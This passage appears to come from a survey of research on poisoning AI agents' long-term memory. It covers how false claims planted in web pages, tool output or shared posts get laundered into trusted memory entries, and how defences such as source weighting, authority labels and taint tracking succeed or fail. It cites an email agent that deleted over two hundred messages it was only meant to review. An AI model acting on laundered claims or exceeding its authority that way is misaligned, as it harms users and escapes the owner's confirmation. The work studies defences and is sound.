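$$\text{score}(m) = w_s \cdot \text{sim}(q, m) + w_t \cdot \tau(m),$$

where $\text{sim}$ is similarity of meaning and $\tau$ depends on the entry's trust level. Untrusted entries have $\tau = 0$, and entries from the user's own conversations have $\tau = 0.7$. An untrusted entry therefore ranks above a conversation entry only if it is more similar to the query by at least

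$$\frac{0.7\, w_t}{w_s}.$$

In the released version of Aegis, with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, this margin was 0.175. The false statements' similarity to the questions was 0.32 higher than the genuine evidence's, which exceeded the margin. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544.

| Source weight | Margin | Accuracy under attack | Planted share of retrieved entries | Planted entry ranked first |
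| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| As released | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Raised | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The released weight had no measurable effect on accuracy ($p = 0.80$). The raised weight recovered part of the loss, but accuracy stayed far below the 0.850 that the system reached without an attack.

In this experiment only the planted entries were untrusted, so the label identified the false ones. Karunanidhi therefore built a version in which about 19% of the stored material was harmless but untrusted, compared with 1.2% that was planted. In this version, the raised weight increased accuracy from 0.3167 to 0.7000. Karunanidhi points out that this figure overstates the defence's effectiveness, because none of the harmless untrusted material contained an answer. Suppressing it removed irrelevant text as well as the attack.

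In another version there was no attack, and the entries that contained the answers were the untrusted ones. Accuracy was 0.8583 without source weights and 0.0417 with the raised weight. With the raised weight, no entry containing an answer reached the model for any of the 120 questions, and the model mostly said that it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer.

The scoring formula explains why the loss was total. A conversation entry with a moderate similarity of 0.5 scores $0.45 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.7 = 0.470$, while an untrusted entry that matches the query perfectly scores 0.450. A store with about 250 exchanges on related subjects will nearly always hold enough moderately similar entries to fill the results. Real deployments are unlikely to have all their evidence in untrusted entries, but Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of questions that depend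 on such entries. If that share is a tenth, the system would lose about a tenth of its answers.

Karunanidhi concludes that no value of $w_t$ works for this kind of score with these data, because a weight that can beat a well-worded attack also shuts out everything untrusted. Karunanidhi suggests reserving places in the search results instead. Aegis, which retrieves 15 entries, might keep 12 places for trusted entries and 3 for untrusted ones, then rank each group by similarity. A well-worded false statement couldn't take a trusted entry's place, and a genuine correction from the web would no longer have to compete with the user's conversations.

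This design is only a proposal. The main experiment planted three false exchanges per question, which could fill all three untrusted places and keep out an honest web page. The model would still have to weigh the entries it receives, so it would need to see which ones were in the untrusted places. Reserving places also depends on correct trust labels.

### Permitting some uses of a claim

A weight or a place in the ranking applies to a whole entry, but SAFE-Mem, the system by Li and colleagues that ties authority to a person's own statements, decides separately for each use of an entry. It sorts claims into five levels by how much they bind the agent. From least to most binding, these are descriptions of what someone said, facts about a subject, preferences, rules and permissions. The agent can use a claim only at the claim's own level or at the highest level its source may establish, whichever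 is lower.

This minimum resembles Singh's, but it gives a yes or no for each request and involves no multiplication, so repeating a claim doesn't help. The sentence about MongoDB on the attacker's page counts only as a description, so the assistant can use it to answer what the page said but not which database the project uses. When Li and colleagues planted five reworded copies of each attack, the success rate against SAFE-Mem stayed between 5.6% and 7.5%. Against A-MemGuard, which looks for agreement among memories, it rose from 36.0% with three copies to 68.1% with five.

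On a benchmark of memory attacks, SAFE-Mem reduced the attack success rate with GPT-5.6-terra from 26.7% to 2.6%. A defence that withheld everything connected with outside content reduced it to 2.7%. But with that defence, the agent could answer only 9.6% of questions about things users had explicitly asked it to remember, because most requests to remember something arrived with a document or web page. The agent answered 86.3% with SAFE-Mem and 75.9% with no defence.

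SAFE-Mem did worse on harmless documents that only suggested something about the user. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent avoided presenting the suggestion as fact in only 48.4% of these cases. The benchmark's attacks target preferences, policies, trusted contacts and procedures, so their low success rate may not carry over to ordinary facts. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that rely on a false fact without borrowing anyone's authority.

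When claims conflict, SAFE-Mem lets the one with the highest authority stand and marks the others as contested. If two share the highest authority, it marks both as contested and the agent reports the disagreement. This keeps the attacker's page from displacing the maintainer's statement. But the rule ignores dates, so if the maintainer announces a real migration, the announcement and the maintainer's own earlier statement could both be marked as contested. The assistant would also need a rule favoring newer claims, applied only among sources entitled to settle the fact.

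### Keeping a claim in dispute

When a system can neither trust a new claim nor rule it out, it can keep using the old value and mark the new one as disputed. Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) tested what an agent gains from seeing such disputes in *StateFuse*. Their system never overwrites a claim. When several values for one fact remain active, it shows the agent the conflict, and a separate rule may select one value or none.

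On 282 MemoryAgentBench questions whose histories contain contradictions, StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly, and so did a simple version that kept only the latest value. When the systems that preserve conflicts could decline to answer if a conflict was close, accuracy dropped to 64.9%, and 2.1% of all questions still got a wrong answer. Without that option, at most 2.5% of answers were wrong, so declining lowered accuracy by 32.6 percentage points and errors by at most 0.4 points. The latest value is nearly always the official answer in this benchmark, so there were few errors to prevent.

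The result was different when the agent could check a disputed fact before acting. In a set of synthetic tasks, Volkov and colleagues gave every system the same number of checks. Agents that could see the conflict always succeeded. Agents whose memory kept a single value succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. Simpler stores that also preserved conflicts did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit to agents that can check comes from keeping both values, not from the rest of StateFuse's design.

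Agents don't always look for a way to resolve conflicting memories. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases in which a user's memories conflict and the evidence can't settle the matter. In 227 of them, the conflict is between sources, such as an insurer's written policy and an exception that someone mentioned in conversation. Even when given all the relevant memories, the five models tested noticed conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their recommendations or asked a question that would resolve the conflict.

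Yang and colleagues list several actions between accepting and rejecting a claim. The agent can make its answer conditional, ask for clarification, postpone the decision, or try something it can undo. If the user asks for a backup script, the coding assistant could write one that first checks which database is running, so that it works whether or not the project has migrated. The assistant could not cover both cases this way if the user asked it to delete the old PostgreSQL server.

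### When to ask

The choice between these actions depends on what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a new claim is true, $F$ the cost of adopting a false claim, $M$ the cost of missing a true one, and $q$ the cost of asking the person entitled to settle the matter. If that person answers correctly, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } (1-p)F, \qquad \text{keep the old value: } pM, \qquad \text{ask: } q.$$

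Asking is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{q}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{q}{F}.$$

Suppose, again as a constructed example, that accepting a false report of a database migration would waste 100 minutes of work, ignoring a true one would waste 20, and answering a question would take the maintainer 2. The assistant should then ask whenever $p$ is between 0.10 and 0.98. It can ignore a web page at 0.05 and accept the maintainer's own statement at 0.99, since each choice would waste 1 minute on average. For a colleague's remark at 0.70, accepting would waste 30 minutes on average and ignoring would waste 14, so the assistant should ask. If each mistake would waste only 3 minutes, the lower limit exceeds the upper one, and asking is never worthwhile.

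If nobody needs the database entry until next month, the assistant can mark the claim as disputed and wait to ask the maintainer until a task depends on it, with almost no downside. Waiting also lets it combine ten pages about MongoDB into one question. Without such grouping, anyone who can publish text the assistant reads could take up the maintainer's time with a stream of plausible claims.

The rule needs an estimate of $p$, which brings back the problem of rating sources. Unlike the ranking formula, it works with a rough estimate. In the example, whether the colleague is right 50% or 90% of the time, the assistant should ask.

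### Independent confirmation and the burden on people

Before asking anyone, the assistant could look for a second source, but it is hard to tell whether two sources are independent. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) studies this problem for lessons that groups of agents draw from their own work. Five agents may report the same lesson because each discovered it, or because all five read one outdated note. The paper's system, GovMem, groups reports that share a prompt, a tool, an earlier event or other context, and doesn't count them as separate votes. It then looks for evidence against the lesson and decides whether to store it, reject it or send it to a person.

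In a synthetic test, counting repetitions led to a store in which 59.7% of the accepted lessons should not have been there. GovMem reduced this to 4.0% and sent 15.1% of candidates to a person. On 120 real candidates from the researchers' own project, the burden was much larger:

| Rule | Accepted entries that were unsafe | Good entries stored without review | Candidates sent to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
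| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Review everything that isn't independent | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

A simple rule that sends every candidate without independent support to a person was almost exactly as safe as GovMem and needed fewer reviews. Even so, an agent that proposed 20 entries a day would ask its user to review about 10 of them. The language model needed the fewest reviews of the three safer methods, but the share of its accepted entries that were unsafe was about three times as high.

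People may not settle these cases easily either. When two reviewers separately labelled 133 candidates from other coding agents, they agreed on 58.6%. They mostly disagreed over whether to reject a suspicious entry or keep it for further review, and after discussion they approved none for automatic storage. Qi and colleagues' candidates were general lessons, which are harder to judge than a claim about which database a team uses, since the maintainer can check that claim from memory.

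*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, makes such reviews quicker by showing only what would change. When the agent wants to store, delete or merge an entry, a person sees the proposed version next to the current one, and the system makes the change only if they approve it. For the coding assistant, the reviewer would see PostgreSQL replaced by MongoDB. Unless they already knew which database was correct, they would also need to see that the new value came from an unrelated website to judge the change.

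Approval can itself give authority to a false claim. In SAFE-Mem, a user's explicit request to keep a claim raises it from the level of its source to the level the user names. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user who agrees to remember a page's recommendation gives it that authority. A maintainer who faces ten approval requests a day may start approving them without reading. Qi and colleagues count how many candidates reach a person, but not how much time each takes or how often a tired reviewer would approve a false one.

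### Costs when nothing is attacking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so a defence's side effects add up even if they are small for each entry. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four simple defences on ordinary LoCoMo conversations, in three runs of 750 turns and 255 questions each. The defences were a filter for typical injection phrases, a check that blocked anything not from the user, a language model that screened each turn before storage, and a language model that judged each memory after retrieval.

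None of the four defences detectably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The model that screened turns blocked 0.4% of them and increased the agent's token use by 1.5%. The model that judged retrieved memories dropped 2.2% of them and increased token use by 3.0%. All four defences together increased token use by 4.5%.

Accuracy scores did not capture all the effects of the last defence. It judged memories again for every question, and withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In an audit of 50 withheld memories, only 2 had content that justified the decision, and 26 were relevant to the question. Withholding the memory turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 3 of those 26 cases, but that is often enough to matter if the missing memory is the only record of a correction. The judging model was given neither the question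 nor the memory's source conversation, and Bhowmik suggests that supplying both might help.

An earlier version of the study reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik then found that the defended and undefended agents had answered with different models, which accounted for 2.9 points of the drop. When both used the same model, the defended agent scored 0.6 points higher, well within the margin of error.

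The check on where a turn came from used no tokens and never blocked anything. LoCoMo doesn't record that information, so the check treated every turn as the user's own.

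## How source information is lost when memories are rewritten

A memory system can weigh a claim by its source only if the source is still attached when the agent uses the claim. Consolidation, in which a language model condenses a long session into a few short entries, often removes the source. The entry "the project uses MongoDB" is shorter than one that also records which page the claim came from and why the assistant was reading it.

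After the coding assistant reads the attacker's page, the claim might go through four forms:

1. The session record contains the page's text, marked as output from the browsing tool.
2. When the session ends, the assistant stores the note "a web page says the project moved to MongoDB".
3. A week later, the memory system merges this note with other entries about the project, and the result is "the project uses MongoDB".
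4. While planning a task, the assistant draws a conclusion from that entry and stores it too: "backups of this project need MongoDB tools".

The third form is what the system would have stored if the maintainer had announced a migration. This is laundering, a process by which a claim from a weak source comes to look as if it had a strong one. Several later decisions depend on the words that dropped out:

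| Later decision | With "a web page says the project moved to MongoDB" | With "the project uses MongoDB" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which database should a backup script use? | PostgreSQL, unless the maintainer confirms the move | MongoDB |
| The maintainer mentions that the project runs on PostgreSQL. What has changed? | Nothing, because the page was wrong | The project seems to have migrated back |
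| Another page on the same site repeats the claim. Is this new evidence? | No, the source is the same | It seems to confirm an established fact |
| The site turns out to be hostile. Which entries should the system remove? | This one and anything based on it | No entry mentions the site |

A later filter can't recover the difference. Let $P$ be the distribution of session records that contain genuine corrections, $Q$ the distribution of those that contain attacks, and $C$ the consolidation step. If $d$ is again the total variation distance, then

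$$d\big(C(P), C(Q)\big) \leq d(P, Q).$$

A session record includes the channel each sentence arrived on, so $d(P, Q)$ can be large even when the wording is identical. If consolidation drops the channel and both kinds of record produce the same entries, the left side is 0, and a filter that reads only the entries can do no better than chance.

### Hearsay stored as fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured what agents do with such entries. The test agent decides whether to grant requests for access to a computer system. Alice, a fictional employee, has only viewer clearance, but a remark in a conversation mentions that she was promoted to admin. In every trial, Mem0 turned this hearsay into a dated record of Alice as an admin. All five models tested then granted every request that admin clearance would cover. (The resulting rate of 72% unauthorised grants reflects only how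 many of the requests Kwon had set above viewer level.)

The cause was consolidation in general, not one product. LangMem produced the same kind of record, and Mem0 turned at least four of five phrasings into unqualified statements whichever of four models did the extraction. Zep did somewhat better. It never recorded "probably an admin" as an unqualified fact in 12 attempts, but it removed the attribution from all 12 attributed claims and stated 11 of 12 rumours as facts.

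A store that kept each remark word for word preserved the original "a user noted". Yet only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took the hint and refused to grant the requests on that basis. The other four granted as many as before. To find out which parts of the original wording matter, Kwon put the false claim directly into the prompt in several forms:

| Form of the false claim | Unauthorised grants, range across five models |
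| --- | --- |
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, with a forged "system of record" as its source | 81% |
| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0–40% |
| The same claim as something "a user thinks" | 0% |
| The same claim, recorded but never verified | 0–1% |

Attribution alone made a large difference only for Claude Haiku 4.5. Tentative wording made a large difference for all the models, although "reportedly" had almost no effect. In the database example, an agent might therefore treat the note "a web page says the project moved to MongoDB" much like "the project uses MongoDB", because the note names a source without expressing any doubt.

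Kwon then told the extracting model to keep a speaker's hedges and attributions instead of recording the claims as settled facts. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent referred 70% of requests to a person, up from 35%. Confident statements stayed confident in memory, and the agent still acted on them correctly.

But it only preserves doubt that was already there, and an attacker has no reason to express any. Four forged endorsements, such as "verified by IT", each led all five models to grant 83% of requests. Singh found the same weakness in reliability scores based on wording. A second source did help. When the agent could also consult an official directory, the three models tested did not wrongly grant any requests, though the directory in this test was always right.

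The same rewriting can do harm without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an admin, but someone had since revoked her clearance. When the revocation came up in the same session, Mem0 and LangMem both stored it, and the agent made no unauthorised grants. When it happened in a session the agent never saw, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. All these scenarios are small and artificial, so the rates don't measure how often deployed agents make such mistakes.

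### The same claim from two sources

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this loss "authority collapse". Suppose a claim's source earns it the label $\ell^{*}$, which permits a set of uses $\Pi(\ell^{*})$, and consolidation produces an entry $m$ whose wording implies the uses $\widehat{\Pi}(m)$. The entry has gained authority it shouldn't have if

$$\widehat{\Pi}(m) \nsubseteq \Pi(\ell^{*}).$$

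This can happen even when the claim is true. A calendar tool can correctly report that Tuesday afternoon is free, but that doesn't mean the user has decided to book it.

The benchmark has 350 pairs of histories adapted from customer-service conversations. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task. In one, the user states the claim, so the agent should act on it. In the other, the claim comes from a tool or the assistant's suggestion, and the agent shouldn't act on it without the user's approval.

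Zhan and colleagues tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from systems such as Mem0, LangMem and Graphiti, with seven models each. Unauthorised claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining combination stored none of these claims. On average, the combinations left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% with their limits intact. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their limits.

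The same systems also failed to store 38.5% of what users had stated themselves, so leaving claims out is not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers marked the claim and required the model to keep it, 55.8% of unauthorised claims gained authority. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%, and the model still stored almost as many claims.

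The researchers then tested what agents do with the entries by supplying the stored claim directly and varying only its form. The last column is the difference between the authorised and unauthorised actions, which is close to zero if the agent can't tell the two cases apart.

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% | −0.9 |
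| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% | 13.1 |
| The claim with a general warning about memory errors | 26.2% | 26.1% | −0.1 |
| The claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% | 48.1 |
| The claim with both the source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% | 51.2 |

The figures are averages over seven models. Without the source, agents acted equally often whether or not they had the authority to act. The general warning made them act less often in both cases but didn't help them tell the two apart. Naming the source in the text helped somewhat, in line with Kwon's results for attribution, but a separate label for what the agent may do with a claim worked far better.

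In practice, a system has to produce these labels itself. Zhan and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the memory and carry out the tasks. Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that supported each stored entry, and a fixed rule converted the sender's role into a label. Gemini took unauthorised actions in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. Authorised tasks succeeded in 39.7% of cases without labels and 40.0% with them. Success stayed low partly because the memory had never stored the relevant claim in 94 of the 350 authorised cases, which labels can't fix.

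In the final test, which used 70 held-out pairs of the 350, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none. This result shows that a model can recover authority while the original messages are still available. It is weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the benchmark has no text designed to make the labelling model pick the wrong message.

### Permissions that nobody granted

Memory errors can give an agent authority that no one granted, even if every source is honest. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites an email agent that compressed its context in February 2026 and lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. It then deleted over two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

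EAL-Bench has a "writer" model that keeps a memory of who may do what, and an "executor" model that handles requests using only this memory. In one case, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. An amendment later narrows the permission to lunches. Then a purchasing system, which has no authority to grant permissions, lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds the refreshments to the stored permission, and the executor approves an order for them.

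A hidden program replays the valid permissions to determine which requests the executor should refuse. The table shows how often it carried out such requests anyway, pooled over seven writers and two executors:

| How the writer kept the memory | Procurement | Cybersecurity | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structured records, written once from the full history | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Free text, updated as each part of the history arrived | 16.5% | 6.1% | 22.0% |
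| Structured records, updated the same way | 26.6% | 10.5% | 45.9% |
| The same, rebuilt from the full history after every three parts | 5.6% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| The same, with an instruction to record only what an authorised approver granted | 8.5% | 20.4% | 11.8% |

Writers did well with the full history but badly when they had to update their own earlier summaries. When memory contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With a correct memory instead, the same requests led to 1 unauthorised action in 390, so the fault lay in the memory, not the executor.

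Cerruti and colleagues traced the false permissions to two kinds of error. In procurement and finance, writers mostly mistook a casual restatement of an old permission for a new grant. In cybersecurity, they mostly tried to record a genuine change but produced an invalid update, which the system rejected, leaving the old permission in force. The instruction about authorised approvers reduced the first error but made the second more common, which is why the cybersecurity rate nearly doubled.

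Agents can even turn their own statements into records of permission. When the history included the executor's log of its decisions, writers created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines. In a control with neutral notices, they created 4.

Rebuilding from the original history works because it goes back to text that still has its sources. Legitimate actions stayed at about the same level or rose, but the writer used up to three times as many input tokens. The benefit is short-lived. In a smaller procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The finance histories ended on a rebuild, so the 0.7% in the table is the rate just after one.

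The researchers also tried deleting every record that cited anyone without the power to grant permissions. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter also removed valid permissions that cited a colleague as well as the approver. Some false permissions remained because they cited the right approver but misstated what the approver had allowed.

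### Carrying the mark of an untrusted source

Computer security has an older technique for keeping track of weak sources. In taint tracking, a system marks untrusted text when it arrives and carries the mark through every later copy, summary or tool output. If a model writes an entry $y$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and labels run from untrusted up to trusted, the entry gets the lowest label among them:

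$$\ell(y) = \min\big(\ell(x_1), \dots, \ell(x_n)\big).$$

The assistant's summary of the attacker's page would then stay untrusted however the model worded it, and so would the later conclusion about backups.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, builds a memory defence called TMA-NM on this rule. It addresses three ways of laundering a claim: the agent summarises untrusted text in its own words, a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied, or several planted entries seem to confirm one another. If $D(x)$ is the authority that a defence gives an entry and $\tau$ is any series of these transformations, the defence is "malleable" when for some entry

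$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x).$$

Louck makes three claims about such defences. First, a check based on an entry's content, or on links inferred from that content, is malleable and lets some attack through. For example, an agent stores a hostile page, paraphrases it into a harmless-looking note, loses the link to the page, and later acts on the note. Second, the system must bind an entry to its origin when writing it, because otherwise an attack is possible. Third, this binding is enough, provided an untrusted claim can gain authority only through at least two independent trusted sources or the user's fresh approval of the specific action.

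TMA-NM applies the check just before the agent takes a consequential action, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. It looks for untrusted entries that support a value the action uses, such as the account that will receive the payment. If it finds any, the action needs the two trusted sources or the user's approval. Text in an untrusted entry claiming that a bank has confirmed the value does not count toward this requirement.

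In tests with eight models, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Defence | Direct attack | After laundering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following links to earlier entries | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking taint within a single session only | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All five setups allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. TMA-NM requested confirmation when only an untrusted source supported a legitimate action. Louck also ran TMA-NM on top of Mem0. Mem0 rewrote the entries when it consolidated them, but TMA-NM kept the labels in a separate record. Attack success fell from 50.0% without TMA-NM to 0% with it, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in both cases. That test had only two attack scenarios and two legitimate ones.

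These comparisons don't show how the rival products would perform, because Louck tested simplified versions of them with fixed rules. The version that follows links, modelled on MemLineage, trusts an entry whenever the link is unclear. A stricter version that rejected unclear cases stopped all laundering through summaries but still let through 74% of attacks made through a trusted tool. It also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin.

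### What the proof assumes

Louck checked the three claims with a program that explores every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two corroborating sources. The program found no violations in the 3,270 states that a system with TMA-NM's rule can reach. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result to larger memories, but no fully mechanical proof yet covers every memory size.

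The model's assumptions matter more than its size. In the model, a paraphrase can change an entry's text and links but not its origin label. The rule for permitting an action is also the definition of a secure outcome. The third claim therefore amounts to saying that a system that obeys the labels is safe if they are correct and survive every rewrite, and making them correct is the hard part.

Source labels first have to be correct when information arrives. TMA-NM assigns them by channel and assumes that each channel is authenticated. This would separate the maintainer's chat message from a web page. But if the maintainer pastes an email into the chat and asks the assistant to look at it, the email arrives on the maintainer's channel and could get the maintainer's label. Output from a compromised tool would likewise get that tool's trusted label.

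The system also has to track which inputs went into a summary. A model can draw on anything in its context window when it writes a note, and the note doesn't show which parts it used. The safe choice is to count every input, but then a single web page makes every entry from that session untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tested a rule like this that gave each entry the lowest label found anywhere in the session. It reduced both unauthorised and authorised actions to 5.1%. A system that counts only the inputs that seem relevant can miss some that the model used. Louck acknowledges a gap of this kind for values that the model pieces together from several fragments in its context.

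Corroboration depends on the two trusted sources being independent. In a test with three models, an attacker who controlled one source never succeeded, while one who controlled two independent sources succeeded 67% of the time. When the same provider ran both sources, the attacker also succeeded 67% of the time if the system counted them separately, but never if it recorded who ran them and counted them as one. Requiring three sources stopped an attacker who controlled two. For a fact such as which database a project uses, even two independent records may be hard to find, in which case the assistant would have to ask the maintainer.

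This still gives genuine corrections a better chance of taking effect than Singh's cap on channel ratings, under which a true report from a weak channel could be overridden. A migration notice on the project's blog could take effect once the maintainer approved an action based on it. However, the procedure may request confirmation too often. As published, it requires extra support whenever any untrusted entry in the search results agrees with the value, so a web page that correctly repeated the maintainer's announcement could trigger a request.

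The guarantee covers only consequential actions. An untrusted entry can still influence an ordinary answer, and Louck reports that this influence remained high under every defence, including TMA-NM. If a user asks which database the project runs on, the assistant could still answer "MongoDB" based on the attacker's page, though it should show where the claim came from.

### The right publisher and the wrong person

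A memory can keep an accurate record of who published a claim and still be wrong about whom the claim concerns. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, found this on a simulated social platform where agents share their experiences. Some posts reported what the publishing agent's user preferred, without claiming that anyone else shared the preference. The publisher's identity stayed attached to each post through storage and retrieval, but the agents that read the posts often stored the preference as their own user's.

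This happened in 75.7% of the relevant entries in A-Mem, 78.1% in Mem0 and 99.0% in Hindsight, another memory system. None of these entries mentioned the publisher, but A-Mem made the same mistake in a further 15.8% of entries that did. When the researchers asked each system to note whose preference an entry described, A-Mem and Hindsight named their own user every time and Mem0 did so for 92.4% of entries. These labels were wrong because the systems had misunderstood the posts.

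The mistake led agents to choose the attacker's tool in 92.37% of cases on average across five memory systems and six models. In a variant that aimed to extract private information, agents passed it to the attacker's tool in 69.57% of cases. The rate depended on how the stored entry attributed the preference. With A-Mem, agents chose the attacker's tool 95.6% of the time when the entry simply gave the preference as the user's, 90.0% when it also named the publishing agent, and 9.1% when it attributed the preference to the right person.

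Bu and colleagues then used the platform's own records to add a reminder, before each memory system stored a post, that the publisher served a different user. In tests with one model, the average attack success rate fell from 94.32% to 32.36%. The rate fell to 6.36% with A-Mem and 11.82% with LangMem, but stayed above 50% with Mem0 and MemOS.

An origin label solves only part of this problem. TMA-NM would mark an entry derived from such a post as untrusted, which should prevent a payment based on it. But it may not treat the choice of a weather service as consequential, and the entry would still describe the wrong person. SAFE-Mem's rule fits this case better, since authority over a person comes only from that person's own statements. The rule works only if the system identifies who made the statement from the platform's records and not from the model's reading of the post. For "prefers MongoDB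 for new projects", the memory would need separate fields for who supplied the claim and whose preference it is.

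## Making corrections take effect and removing false facts

Suppose the coding assistant stores the attacker's claim as "the project uses MongoDB" and then uses that entry to write the deployment note "before each release, back up the database with MongoDB's tools". The maintainer later says that the project still runs on PostgreSQL, and the assistant changes the entry. A rule that replaces one value with another would not change the note, because the note gives a release step, not a value for the project's database.

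At the next release, the assistant retrieves the note and tries to back up a database that doesn't exist instead of the real one. It may also infer from the note that the project uses MongoDB and save this as a new entry. That entry would be newer than the maintainer's correction, so last-write-wins would make MongoDB the current value again without further action by the attacker.

### Old answers that an agent stores again

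Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, studied how an agent's own writes multiply an old claim. They define Memory Echo as the extra space in search results that a claim gains when an agent repeatedly retrieves and re-stores it without new evidence. For each of 190 questions, they planted an old answer in the memory and created three histories. In the first, the memory stored the answer once. In the second, the agent also retrieved it six times without writing anything. In the third, the agent retrieved it six times and stored a reworded copy each time. Every history then received the same verified correction.

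Before the correction, the old claim's share of the search results, weighted by rank and similarity, was about 0.39 in the first two histories and 0.93 in the one with copies. After the correction, the agent never gave the old answer in the first two histories, but it did in 19.5% to 23.2% of cases in the one with copies, depending on the memory system. The old claim's share hardly changed over 30 further searches, so the problem doesn't fade when the agent stops making copies.

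The researchers' remedy, called FPA, leaves the store unchanged and filters what the answering model receives. It groups records that descend from the same source and lets only one of them through. It also withholds old records that a verified correction has replaced, and tells the model to prefer verified evidence. A final check can replace the model's draft with a short verified answer. Accuracy changed as follows:

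| Memory system | DeepSeek V4 Flash, without → with FPA | Kimi K2.6, without → with FPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-Mem | 83.4% → 100% | 81.8% → 100% |
| Mem0 | 82.4% → 100% | 82.1% → 100% |
| CoM | 81.3% → 83.2% | 72.9% → 82.6% |
| LangMem | 82.9% → 85.0% | 75.8% → 83.9% |

The DeepSeek figures without FPA equal the averages of the results with and without copies. In the tests with copies, accuracy was only 64.2% to 68.4%, so the table understates the harm.

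Much of the improvement came from giving the model the right answer. With DeepSeek, withholding records that had been replaced reduced the rate of old answers from 10.6% to 1.0%, but accuracy stayed at about 82%. When Li and colleagues also limited each source to one record, accuracy fell to 63.7%, and it rose to 91.2% only after they added the verified evidence. In a separate test where the correction was missing or unreliable, FPA lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2% because the filter had removed the old context and had nothing reliable to replace it with.

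FPA also relied on the benchmark's labels to identify which records shared a source, and real systems often lose this information during consolidation. The old answers came from unrelated questions, and some made no sense. For example, the old answer to a question about where someone had moved from was "abstract art". A model may reject such an answer more easily than a plausible one, such as "MongoDB" for a question about a database.

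### Revoked records that agents still follow

Some memory systems keep old records but mark them as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether the mark stops an agent from acting on the record. They gave each of five systems a revoked policy that permitted something harmful and a newer policy that forbade it. One revoked policy, for example, allowed a software deployment after a single review. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action.

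The researchers sometimes wrote the revocation in the system's own format and sometimes stated it only in ordinary text, which the system had to interpret.

| Memory system | Revocation in the system's own format | Revocations it recorded from text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphiti | Returns the old policy, with a mark that an application can check | 4 of 9 |
| Zep | Not testable, because its interface doesn't allow such a write | 6 of 9, but the application can't see the mark |
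| Mem0 | Withholds the old policy unless a developer changes a setting | 0 of 9 |
| LangMem | Deletes the old policy | 0 of 9 |
| Cognee | Deletes the old policy | 0 of 9 |

Shen and colleagues measured the consequences in Graphiti and in Mem0 with the changed setting, where they could confirm that the mark was in place. The revoked policy ranked first in all 81 combinations of scenario and model in each system, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate ranged from 0% to 94.4% across the nine invented scenarios, so the average is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice.

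The agents received only the text of the two policies, so they couldn't see which one the system had revoked. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced the unsafe rate only to 37.2%. A filter that removed marked records before the agent read anything reduced it to zero. Checking where a record came from wouldn't have helped, because the old policy also came from the organisation itself.

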